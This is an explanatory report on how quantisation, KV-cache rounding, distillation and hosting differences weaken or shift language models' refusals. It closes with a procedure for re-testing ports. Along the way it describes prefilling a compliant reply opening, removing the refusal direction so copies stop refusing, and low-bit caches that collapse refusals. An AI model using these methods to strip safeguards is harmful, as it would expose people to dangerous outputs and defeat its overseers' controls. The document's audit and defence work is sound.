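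In other cases the software does change the arithmetic. Ferrara notes that a program may multiply the numbers in a 4-bit file at either 4-bit or 16-bit precision, depending on the code it uses for the processor, so the same file can produce different results.

Users of an online service usually cannot check any of this. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that only one of seven hosting companies, Together AI, publishes the precision of each model it serves. Together AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision. Microsoft's Azure service also applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not, so Azure can block a request that the same model would answer on OpenAI's service.

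Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosted open models over the last three months of 2025. Their data come from their employer, a company that routes requests between hosts. Some DeepSeek models were available from 23 hosts. Hosts offering the same model differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Neither study compared refusal rates between hosts. Differences in precision and filtering give good reason to expect some variation, but its size is unknown.

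### Controllers, timing and displays

A game port can contain every level and still play differently with another controller, at another speed or on another screen. A missing chat template is like a controller with its buttons wired wrongly. Players would notice the wiring at once, and anyone would notice that Patodiya's files generated both sides of a conversation.

Rounding the KV cache is closer to changing a game's timing. *Sonic the Hedgehog* ran slowly in Britain even though nobody had cut anything from it, and rounding the cache also removes nothing from the model. But players can see that a game is slow from the first screen, while a person who asked Mistral 7B for recipes would have little chance of noticing that it had lost 15% of its refusals because of its 4-bit cache.

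A host's content filter is more like a display, since it changes what reaches the user without changing the program behind it. But a host can change the filter or the model's numerical precision overnight and keep the same model name, while a television stays the same until its owner replaces it.

The comparison with console ports is weakest for temperature. If a port's input delay is always the same, players can learn to press a button three frames early. But a higher temperature makes a model's answers vary more from one attempt to the next, and someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one of many attempts to succeed.

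## Why can refusal change while ability stays the same?

Quantisation slightly changes almost every weight in a model. The model keeps most of its abilities, but refusal seems to depend on a small part of its internal activity, which the usual methods and checks don't specifically protect. This explains fairly well why refusal is fragile, but it explains much less well why some builds lose refusals while others gain them or stay the same.

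### What quantisers try to preserve

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, blame the goal that quantisers pursue. Most calibrated methods try to keep each layer's output close to the original's on the calibration text. If W is the layer's weights, X is the signals that reach it and Q stands for rounding, they minimise

‖WX - Q(W)Q(X)‖²

or, if they round only the weights, the same formula with X left alone. It adds up squared errors over all outputs and all tokens, and no term in it refers to refusal.

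The calibration text also has little to do with refusal. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds used 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or 65,536 tokens of general text. Even if one sequence had been a refusal determined by its first five tokens, those tokens would have made up less than 0.01% of the total.

Perplexity, the usual check on the result, has a similar weakness. On Wikipedia text, models that have had no safety training get better (lower) perplexity scores. Wee and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity from 6.14 to 7.23. A build that drifted back towards the model's state before it learned to refuse could therefore look like an improvement.

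Wee and colleagues tested the effect of the quantiser's objective by quantising Llama 3.1 8B several times in the same framework, changing only what the quantiser minimised. They rounded both the weights and the signals between layers to four bits. Minimising squared error kept the outputs closest to the original's but gave the lowest SafetyBench score, 57.2 against the original's 62.6. Minimising KL divergence scored 58.0. An objective with an added safety term scored 60.1, although its outputs matched the original's less closely.

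So the most faithful build is not necessarily the safest. But the experiment is weak evidence about refusal, because it used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on which a Llama copy with its refusals removed scored exactly the same as the original. The builds also lost ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they all fell by about six points, from 68.3 to between 62.2 and 62.8.

The goal also can't explain why a model becomes more or less compliant. Round-to-nearest does not optimise for it, yet one model became more compliant and another less in Kaya's round-to-nearest builds. The lack of protection allows refusals to change but does not determine the direction.

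### A few tokens and one direction

Two findings from 2024 suggest why refusal might be easier to disturb than other behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity.

Kaya's results for unquantised models show that the first few tokens of a reply can greatly affect whether it is harmful. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful replies to 6.4% of requests when it began the reply itself, 29.0% when Kaya supplied the first two tokens of a compliant reply, and 30.6% when Kaya supplied eight. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 1.6%, 10.9% and 18.0%. Rounding can turn a refusal into an answer by changing the first word, whereas changing one word in the middle of a summary rarely matters.

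At each layer, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of such numbers. If h is the state and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the projection h · r measures how strongly the state contains that pattern. Subtracting (h · r)r from the state removes the pattern and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. People use this method to make modified copies of models, and these copies no longer refuse.

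Perplexity depends on the whole state, so damage to one direction could easily have little effect on it. But Xu and colleagues show that if rounding adds equal noise in every direction, the refusal direction is more vulnerable than the rest only if its signal is weaker than average. If it carries a hundredth of the average energy, its signal-to-noise ratio is a hundred times lower than average. They suggest that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the state as a whole, but they assumed the energy ratio behind this figure rather than measuring it.

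The location of refusal also varies between models. Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache of one layer at a time to three bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer turned 68.8% of refusals into compliance. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding a single layer never turned more than 23.5% of refusals into compliance, but 33 of the 48 layers each turned more than 10%. When they rounded the whole cache, Qwen's replies always diverged from the original model's at the first token, while Mistral 7B's diverged anywhere from the first token to the thirty-first. The 2024 findings therefore describe some models better than others.

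*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a version of the same work by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou for ICML 2026, describes a spectrum from concentrated to widely spread refusal. It attributes a model's place on that spectrum to its post-training rather than its architecture. Training one base model in two ways and comparing the results would test that claim directly.

### Requests near the edge

A model may refuse one request decisively and another only just. Suppose that m, the margin, is the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying, and that rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of s. The chance that a refusal turns into compliance is then

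Φ(-m / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If the margin is half the size of s, the chance is 31%. If it is twice s, the chance is 2.3%, and at three times s it is about 0.1%. Noise of this kind leaves firm refusals alone and tips the weak ones.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests the formula on reward models, which choose between two replies by scoring each one. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantiser, at least 88.9% of the choices that changed had a margin below twice the noise before quantisation. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. For one quantised Qwen2.5-3B judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, including many with wide margins.

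Narrow margins explain why even Kaya's nearly perfect 8-bit builds changed some individual answers, although repeated runs with the same weights always gave identical text. Random word choice also changes answers. Two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B with random word choice received different labels on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit build differed on 19.4%.

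Noise that pushes equally in both directions can still change the overall refusal rate. If a model only just refuses 100 requests and only just answers 20, and a fifth of each group flips, it loses 20 refusals and gains four. This could explain some of the lost refusals on plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the original models refuse. On jailbreaks, a model might have more borderline answers than borderline refusals, so the same noise would make it refuse more. If this is the cause, any random disturbance of the same size should shift the rate in the same direction, which Kaya went on to test.

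However, balanced noise can't explain a collapse in refusals. The margin is positive for every request that the original model refuses, so the formula gives each refusal a less than 50% chance of being lost, no matter how strong the noise is. Yet Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost more than 90% of their refusals after rounding of the KV cache. In those cases, rounding must either push most requests towards an answer or remove the signal for refusal, so that the model answers by default.

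### Extreme values in the KV cache

Xu and colleagues attribute such collapses to how the quantiser sets its step. Each position in the cache's lists of keys and values is a channel, and a few channels have far wider ranges than the rest. If all the channels share one scale, the widest sets the step for all of them, just as one large weight does for its group.

Suppose the widest channel covers a range of 30 and the channel that carries refusal covers a range of 2. If they share a scale, three bits divide the range of 30 into seven steps of about 4.3, so every number in the refusal channel rounds to one or two values. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of about 0.29. The average squared error grows with the square of the step, so a separate scale would remove 1 - (2/30)², or 99.6%, of the channel's error. If the refusal channel had a range of 27, a separate scale would remove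 only 1 - (27/30)², or 19%.

The overlap between refusal and the extreme channels therefore determines how much finer scaling can help. Refusal carried by ordinary channels can also fail, so the overlap does not determine whether refusal fails. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap indirectly, by giving every channel in a model's most sensitive layer its own scale and calculating the share of lost refusals that came back. That share was 100% for Gemma, 87.5% for DeepSeek 7B, 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.0% for Yi-1.5-9B.

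They then mixed the channels before rounding, which spreads out the extreme values. This should help a model whose refusals depend on ordinary channels and harm one whose refusals depend on extreme ones. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma went from losing 91.7% of its refusals to losing none, while Qwen's loss rose from 80.2% to 92.4%. Those results fit the explanation well, but with a 4-bit cache the same mixing reduced Qwen's loss from 90.3% to 78.6%, when the explanation predicts a rise.

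DeepSeek 7B also fits the theory poorly. KIVI, a published quantiser that gives each key channel its own scale, recovered 96.8% of Gemma's lost refusals at two bits but only 22.1% of DeepSeek's, although the layer test had suggested that DeepSeek would benefit too. Overlap also can't by itself explain why Qwen is the most fragile model in the study, because refusal signals in wide channels should survive a shared scale fairly well. None of the eleven models came close to complete overlap, so the study has no clear example of that part of the theory.

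This explanation covers the cache but not the weight quantisers in the earlier audits, which already give each small group of weights its own scale and still change refusal.

### Does the pattern of the rounding error matter?

Kaya's main experiment separates the effect of the rounding error's size from the effect of its pattern. If refusal is simply fragile, any error as large as that from 4-bit rounding should affect a model the same way, whereas if the pattern matters, other errors of that size should have different effects.

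Kaya took the two 4-bit builds whose behaviour had shifted and calculated the rounding error of every weight. The next step was to add altered versions of those errors to the original weights:

- The mirror image reverses the sign of every error.
- The shuffled versions keep the same errors within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights.
- The random versions use bell-curve noise of the same overall size.
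- Two more versions halve or double the real error.

The table shows these changes applied to the two weights from the earlier example, 0.33 and -0.06, whose rounding errors were -0.03 and -0.04. It also gives the measured shifts in points, with positive numbers meaning more harmful or compliant replies. Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B with the start of a compliant reply already written for it, and Llama-3.2-3B with jailbreak prompts.

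| Error added | 0.33 becomes | -0.06 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0.36 | -0.02 | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, mean of three | 0.29 | -0.09 | +0.6 | -4.8 |
| Random noise, mean of three | varies | varies | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Half the real error | 0.315 | -0.08 | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Real error | 0.30 | -0.10 | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Double the real error | 0.27 | -0.14 | +10.7 | -17.8 |

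The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and -1.1 for Llama, and Kaya could not distinguish either average from zero. So neither model simply shifts in the same direction whenever it is disturbed. The shifts grew almost in proportion to the real error, and the estimates changed sign when the error did.

We would expect this if each weight had a small, roughly constant effect on the tendency to comply per unit of change. The total shift would then be about g · E, where E is the list of errors in the weights and g is the list of those effects. Reversing the sign of E would reverse the shift, and halving E would halve it. Random errors would raise the tendency to comply as often as they lowered it, so their average effect would be zero, though a single set could still shift it substantially.

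Ability responds differently, which may most directly explain why it can stay the same while refusal changes. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict text well, so a small step in any direction tends to make prediction slightly worse, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the step's size. Kaya's figures fit this account. For Llama, the real error and its mirror image both made perplexity worse, by about 4% and 6%, while their estimated effects on compliance had opposite signs. Halving the real error cut the rise in perplexity to about an eighth but kept more than half of the shift in behaviour. The build with half the error had a jailbreak compliance rate 5.8 points lower than the original's, but its perplexity was only 0.5% worse, a difference that an ordinary check would probably miss.

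The experiment has weak points. Neither mirror image differed significantly from the original on its own, although each differed clearly from the real build. Llama's shuffled errors produced nearly half the real shift on average, so the mix of error sizes in each group may matter as well as their exact arrangement. The experiment also used only six sets of shuffled or random errors, and for Llama the resulting shifts ranged from -7.3 to +6.5 points.

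Kaya ran the full set of controls only on the two cases that had already shifted. This selection makes the real errors look unusually powerful compared with random ones. A build's rounding error may be much like one draw from a wide range of possible errors, most with little effect and some with a large one. That would help explain why audits of different builds of the same model disagree.

### Measurements inside the model

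Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost intact in the AWQ and GPTQ builds, although a build that has lost refusals might be expected to have a damaged one if refusal depends on one direction. Its cosine with the original direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed above 0.97 in every build. The direction therefore turned by at most about 14 degrees, even in the Llama-3.2-1B build whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points.

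Three other measurements did no better at picking out the dangerous builds:

- Kadadekar measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. Changes in this did not distinguish dangerous builds from harmless ones.
- Changes in how confident the model was, and in how well that confidence matched its accuracy, were also uninformative.
- The neurons (individual units in the network) that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This was very unlikely to be chance, but it was just as true of builds that had kept their refusals.

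With only eleven quantised builds, Kadadekar could have missed a modest relationship. The last result suggests that quantisation disturbs the parts of a model involved in safety more than other parts, but it can't be used to predict which builds will change.

A direction can also stay intact while the model's state moves along it. Kaya measured this movement just before each reply began, and the first results looked promising. The real error moved Qwen2.5-3B's state 0.80 units away from refusal, and a larger amount of it moved the state further from refusal. The mirror image of the error moved the state slightly towards refusal.

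Other builds did not fit the pattern. One with random noise moved Qwen's state by 0.66 units, and one in the MXFP4 format moved it by 0.61, but neither became significantly more compliant. The default 4-bit build moved the state by 1.42 units on the jailbreak prompts, also without a significant change in behaviour. For Llama, the double-size error had the largest effect on behaviour but moved the state in the wrong direction. Across the Llama builds, movement and behaviour were only weakly related.

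Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (*Silent Alarm*, 2026) tried to measure whether a model recognises danger, separately from whether it refuses. They estimated which words the model was ready to produce just before it replied, and counted those linked to risk or illegality. Their score is the chance that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt containing alarming words, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

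Four-bit rounding lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.895 to 0.854, but its share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, words linked to compliance became relatively more common on dangerous prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this shift the main vulnerability of quantised models, but the share of harmful answers did not rise in any of their six models at four bits. These internal signals may indicate a weakness that harder prompts would expose, but the experiment did not test that.

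### What nobody can yet point to

Kaya's experiment shows that the particular rounding error matters, but it does not show what the errors that shift behaviour have in common. On Llama-3.2-3B, the MXFP4 build's rounding errors are almost unrelated to those of the default 4-bit build (cosine 0.07). Yet both builds became less compliant with jailbreaks, and the MXFP4 build changed more. This could be a coincidence, or the two formats could share some property that nobody has identified. It is also unclear why the default build's behaviour shifted on jailbreaks but not when Kaya supplied the start of the reply.

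The largest losses of refusal are the least understood. None of Kaya's random or shuffled errors changed compliance by more than 7.3 points, but refusal fell by more than 50 points in some of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. No one has run a matched test on those builds, so the cause could be the calibration, the software or the rounding itself.

Changes in a game port are much easier to trace. Garry Kitchen could name the two stages missing from his *Donkey Kong* and count the processor cycles that forced him to narrow the playing area. Even the arcade game's accidental failure at level 22 has a single cause, a sum too large for one byte. The closest equivalent in a quantised Llama-3.2-3B is a set of small errors spread over 197 tables of weights. Kaya can show that these errors together make the model refuse more jailbreaks, but not which tables are responsible.

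## Which losses can be predicted before testing?

Before testing a port, a developer can estimate which of a model's answers are most likely to change and, less exactly, how many will. Nobody can yet predict whether a particular 4-bit build will refuse more or less often than its original.

Some losses in game ports were easy to predict. Coleco limited Garry Kitchen to a 4 KB cartridge for his *Donkey Kong*, so anyone who knew the limit could have guessed that the game would lose content, though not which stages, because that was a choice. Cartridge size was also only a rough guide to how much a port would lose. Nintendo's version of *Donkey Kong* lost a stage, but its *Donkey Kong Jr.* kept all four on a cartridge of the same size.

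The PlayStation 4 port of *Ultra Street Fighter IV* had delayed controls, which the memory budget would not have helped anyone predict. The PlayStation 4 was more powerful than a console that already ran the game, so the obvious prediction was that the port would lose nothing.

### Bits per weight

The number of bits is the closest equivalent to a cartridge's size, and developers know it before they quantise the model. In Ferrara's derivation, which assumes evenly spaced values, removing one bit quadruples the average squared rounding error. The audits of refusal broadly support the expectation that fewer bits do more damage, as they found more at two or three bits than at eight.

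*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, reports that quantising a model to two bits usually causes a sudden drop in performance. It distinguishes models that compute much as before with less precise information from models whose computation breaks down. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that simple rounding to two bits changed the most probable next token at 94% to 100% of positions.

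Predictions about 8-bit quantisation are less dependable. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) recorded five predictions before analysing two decision-making models. It correctly predicted that 4-bit builds would change more decisions than restarting the software or switching to another program. It also predicted that switching programs would change at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantisation, but switching changed fewer.

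An average change can also be a poor guide to what will happen to a single model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding lowered refusals by an average of 4.2 points across eight small models, but the fall was significant in only three. At eight bits, the only significant change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused 12.3 points more often.

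The rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-weight model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. At four bits, using one scale for each whole table of weights changed 76% of its choices, while using one for every 32 weights changed 5.5%. A standard 8-bit setting changed 30%, but leaving one layer unrounded reduced that to 2.9%.

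### Which answers are most at risk

The original model's margins, the gaps between its scores for refusing and complying, give a better forecast for individual answers. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Run the original on each prompt and record its margin, m.
2. Make the build and run both versions on a separate set of prompts. The standard deviation of the change in margin is the noise, s.
3. For each prompt in the first set, calculate the chance of a changed answer, Φ(-|m| / s).
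4. Sort the prompts by that chance to see which are most at risk, and add up the chances to estimate how many answers will change.

If s = 1, answers with margins of 0.2, 1 and 3 have a 42%, 16% and 0.1% chance of changing. The expected number of changes is 0.58.

Sorting by risk needs only the original's margins, so a porter can do it before making any build. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests this on two models that fill in many tokens at once. When quantisation changed one token in a pair but not the other, ranking by the original's margins correctly put the changed token as the riskier one in 98.7% of cases for one model and 93.9% for the other. Estimating the number of changes was harder. The formula was very accurate once the researchers fitted the noise level to the observed changes, but it overestimated the chance of a change when they chose the noise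 level before knowing which quantiser would be used.

*The Vulnerability Window* reports a similar result for reward models. It estimated the noise on half of the comparisons and tested the formula on the other half. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations of model and quantiser, typically by 20% to 45%. The bell curve also did not improve the ranking, because sorting by margin alone gives the same order. Counting the changes in a sample gave a better estimate of the number of changes on similar prompts.

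In that study, a common 4-bit format changed 6.8% of choices in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.2% in one with eight billion, partly because the larger model made fewer close choices relative to its noise. In the bias tests by Hua and colleagues, uncertain answers also changed most often, but larger models had no consistent advantage.

Different quantisation methods tend to produce large errors on the same texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on web text and found that the errors of paired methods had an average correlation of 0.82. The strength of the original model's internal signals partly predicted which texts would have large errors. Testing one quantised version of a model might therefore help predict how another will behave, although web text is a poor substitute for harmful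 requests.

Losses can still be sudden. Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the KV cache. A refusal whose margin is more than 1.65 times the noise has less than a 5% chance of changing. If a single layer determines every refusal, the margins tend to be similar, so a small increase in noise can put many refusals at risk at once. A good result at six bits would then be weak evidence that the model will do well at four bits.

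### Shrinking margins and first-order theory

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). According to Kaya, their study of sixteen models found that quantisation shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. A simple version of the idea is a straight line:

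new margin = c × old margin + b

A porter measures some margins before and after quantisation, finds the c and b that fit them best, and uses the line to predict the rest. If c is between 0 and 1, margins shrink. Refusals keep positive margins, so shrinking alone doesn't turn them into compliance, but it makes weak refusals easier to turn. The offset, b, shifts every margin by the same amount. With c = 0.8 and b = -0.5, margins of 2.0, 0.4 and -0.3 become 1.1, -0.18 and -0.74, so only the middle answer changes from refusal to compliance.

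Khan and Tiwari tested a line of this kind on their decision model. It predicted the share of changed choices on new items to within 1.1 points when they rounded the weights, but was wrong by up to 9.0 points when they removed layers or other parts. They also found that the margins had moved by an offset instead of shrinking. In *The Vulnerability Window*, margins did shrink under some quantisers, but allowing for this did not improve the predictions.

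The line would be most useful for refusal if a porter could know the offset b in advance, since a large negative b would mean a general move towards compliance. So far, porters can only find b by measuring the finished build.

Razan and Shivam tried to predict changes in refusal more directly in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). Like the earlier formula for Kaya's results, a first-order theory adds up the effects of the errors in each weight. Suppose two weights change a refusal's margin by 3 and -4 per unit of error, and each has a random error of typical size 0.02. The noise in the margin is 0.02 × √(3² + 4²), or 0.1. A refusal with a margin of 0.2 has a 2.3% chance of turning into compliance.

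Razan and Shivam compared random noise with real 4-bit rounding errors, using the margin at the first token of the reply. Kaya reports that the noise model predicted too few changes, but that the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. The prediction may have been too low because real errors can all push the margin in the same direction. In the example, errors of -0.02 and 0.02 would lower the margin by 0.14, more than the typical random change.

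Noise models therefore predict too many changes for reward models and too few for refusals. No single adjustment can correct both errors, but noise models still rank answers by risk reliably in both cases.

### How many answers change, and in which direction

Churn, the number of answers that change, is easier to predict than the shift, the net change in the score, because the shift also depends on how far the changes cancel out. In one case from *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 119 of a reward model's 2,985 choices. Sixty became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

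Felicio found that total variation gives a simple estimate of how many token choices change. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an altered copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.1. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation.

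KL divergence, which porters report more often than total variation, was a poorer guide to how many tokens had changed. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different originals and texts, the model with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases. It had the lower total variation in 1%.

However, total variation doesn't show the direction of a change. A build that gives the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 also has a total variation of 0.1, but it has become more likely to refuse. An estimate based on ordinary text may be too low for unusual prompts. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of choices on the kinds of question their model had trained on and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones, where changes were more frequent than total variation suggested.

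If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about the square root of the number of changes, or about 11 choices (0.4 points) for 119 changes. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* uses similar reasoning to calculate the smallest shift that a test can reliably detect. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, that shift is at most about 2.8 × √(churn / number of prompts). If churn is 10%, a test with 500 prompts can reliably detect a shift of four points. A porter can therefore use an advance estimate of churn to choose the size of a test, but not to predict its result.

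Some builds shift much further than the square-root rule suggests. When Kaya gave jailbreak prompts to the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, 67 labels changed. Chance would typically produce a net change of about eight, but the build complied with 41 fewer prompts than the original. When Kaya sent both versions the same prompts with the reply already begun as "Sure, here is", the shift shrank to just -1.3 points. A shift measured in one setting may therefore not predict how the same build will respond to the same requests in another.

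The direction of the change can also depend on the quantisation method. *The Vulnerability Window* includes a test in which reward models had to pick a correct solution over persuasive wrong ones. One 4-bit method made the smaller models in one family more likely to pick a wrong solution, as 146 choices changed from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. A different 4-bit method had the opposite effect in another family.

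Kaya concludes that nothing measured in the study, from bits per weight to movement along the refusal direction, predicts which 4-bit builds will shift.

### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Kadadekar took a more practical approach by looking at how a build words its refusals. In Kadadekar's audit, builds that had lost refusals tended to open the remaining ones in more varied ways and to make them longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four measurements:

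- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For example, one Llama 2 model began all 79 of its refusals with the same words, so its first measurement is 1 and its second is 1/79.

To score a build, Kadadekar takes the size of each measurement's change from the original, rescales the changes so that the smallest in the study counts as 0 and the largest as 1, and adds them up using weights. Measurements that correlated more strongly with lost refusals get more weight. A score below 0.10 means low risk, 0.10 to 0.40 moderate risk, and 0.40 or more high risk.

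The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which had the largest fall in refusals, scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal was 68 tokens longer.

At the 0.10 threshold, the index flagged all ten dangerous combinations (the nine hidden cases and the near miss) and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low-risk. Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same 45 builds, so this is a weak test. Kadadekar then left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and got the same result. But the measurements and threshold were still chosen using the full data, and the 44 builds still included others of the same model as the one left out. Detecting ten out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

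A much simpler rule, flagging every AWQ and GPTQ build and every GGUF build at two or three bits, also catches all ten. It leaves 22 builds unflagged, while the index leaves 23. This rule was also chosen with hindsight, but a porter can apply it by reading the file name. To calculate the index, they must first collect the build's replies to harmful requests and find the refusals, which they could then count instead of calculating the index.

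Kadadekar reports that the index did better than the change in refusal rate alone, which caught eight of the ten dangerous builds. This is surprising because a large fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous build. The comparison may have used a different count of refusals.

The index also doesn't account for the direction of each change, so a build that refuses more requests could get a high score. Kadadekar presents it as a way to decide which builds need a full safety test, and warns that it needs recalibration for other models and software. Nobody has yet tested it on independent data. Kadadekar looked for a public set of refusals from compressed versions of the same model and found none.

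### Gaps in a student's training

Developers can predict some of the losses in a distilled model by checking its training data. If a kind of refusal appears in neither the teacher's answers nor the distilled model's own earlier training, the model will probably lack it.

Khan and Tiwari measured a similar gap after removing 12 layers from their decision model and training the remaining 16 on the original's answers. Training reduced the share of choices that differed from the original's from 44% to 9% on familiar kinds of question, but only from 62% to 45% on unfamiliar ones. The comparison shows that a student is likely to be weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question, though the experiment used one small model that does not write text or refuse requests.

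The data is less help in predicting whether a student will keep refusals it already has, since even harmless training material can weaken them.

The effects of removing layers without retraining are harder to predict than those of rounding. Khan and Tiwari found that rounding two different models to four bits changed 11.0% and 13.2% of the models' choices. Removing six layers changed 3.7% of choices in one model and 21.4% in the other.

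### Predictability by kind of port

The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on KV caches and chat templates.

| Kind of port | What a porter can predict | From what information | Strength of evidence | Nearest game case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | Few changed answers and usually little shift in refusals | Bits per weight and rounding method | Fairly strong, with exceptions such as SmolLM2-1.7B | PlayStation ports from similar arcade hardware |
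| 4-bit weights | Which answers are most at risk and roughly how many will change, but not the direction of the shift | The original's margins and a noise estimate from the build | Strong for the ranking and moderate for the number, mostly from tasks other than refusal | Delayed controls in *Ultra Street Fighter IV* |
| 2-bit or 3-bit weights | More damage than at eight bits | Bits per weight | Strong on average, weaker for a single build | Missing stages in *Donkey Kong* on the Atari 2600 |
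| Rounded KV cache | More lost refusals at very low precision, but not where the collapse begins | Bits per cached number and number format | Moderate, from one study of eleven models | Slower *Sonic the Hedgehog* in Britain |
| Distilled student | Weakness on subjects missing from all of its training | The teacher's answers and the student's earlier training | Moderate for missing behaviours, weak for refusals it already had | A game rebuilt from a videotape |
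| Model with layers removed | Some changed answers, but not how many | Number and position of the layers | Weak, from two small models that do not write text | *Final Fight* without the Industrial Area |
| Different software | Invented turns of conversation if the chat template is missing | The model file and the program's settings | Moderate, from two faulty files and a study of user reports | "Press Start" on a controller with no Start button |

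## What should be tested again after every port, and how?

After every port, the porter should send the same prompts to the original and the new build and compare how often each refuses. The amount of testing depends on the port. A distilled student needs a full safety evaluation, and a new low-bit build needs a direct comparison with its original. A change of software or cache needs a shorter check, and a longer one if the results look wrong.

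### The procedure

These steps follow the design that Kaya used to compare builds, with additions from other audits:

1. Record the exact model file, software version, chat template, system prompt, cache format and sampling settings.
2. Make a control by converting the original to eight bits with the same software.
3. Choose harmful and harmless prompts in every language the product supports, and keep some back for a second test.
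4. Send the same prompts to the original, the control and the build, and let the replies finish.
5. Label the replies without knowing which version wrote them, and check a sample of the judge's labels by hand.
6. Compare the build with the original prompt by prompt, then do the same for the control.

The 8-bit control shows how much the labels vary when the weights have barely changed. If the control's refusal rate also shifts, the cause may be the template, the software or the judge instead of 4-bit rounding. An 8-bit build can also behave differently from the original, as SmolLM2-1.7B did when it refused more often, so the tester has to compare the two before relying on the control.

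Running the original twice, as Kaya did, also helps to rule out the software as a source of random changes. When the port moves to a different program, the tester can first run the full-precision original in both programs to separate the effect of the program from that of rounding.

If the model is small, these tests don't need a data centre. Kaya's whole study of three models took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory.

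### Prompts and settings

Some of the harmful prompts should be ones the original model answers about half the time, so that the refusal rate can rise or fall. Xu and colleagues used 840 harmful requests from two public sets, 450 prompts that test for over-refusal, and 541 tasks that test whether a model follows formatting instructions. They added 63 prompts of their own, including requests for private data and jailbreaks disguised as scenes from a novel.

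The test should also include more than one kind of harmless prompt. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused 12.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the original refused 21.0%. The two versions refused ordinary safe prompts that sound dangerous about equally often. Either set alone would have missed one of these results.

The prompts held back in step 3 guard against lucky results. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks less often than the original did, by 14.5 percentage points on a first set of 200 and by 10.3 on 400 new ones. The largest of several results is usually partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink in a second test.

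Ferrara recommends open questions in more than one language, because multiple-choice tests missed the stereotypes in the models' longer answers. The tester should compare each language separately, since a pooled rate could hide a loss in one of them. The same applies to social groups in tests of bias.

If the tester of a multiple-choice test discards answers that the software cannot read, some questions will have an answer from only one version of the model. Hua and colleagues avoided this by calculating each option's probability under the model, averaged over the option's tokens, and taking the most probable option as the answer, which gives every question an answer from both versions.

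The test should use the template and system prompt that users will get. For some comparisons, Kaya converted the prompts to tokens in advance and checked that the server had processed the same number. This isolates the effect of rounding but misses any fault in how the product applies its template, so some prompts should go through the finished app. Xu and colleagues ran their main tests without a system prompt. When they added one that stressed safety to tests with a 2-bit cache, Mistral 7B's share of lost refusals fell by 35.0 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 10.5.

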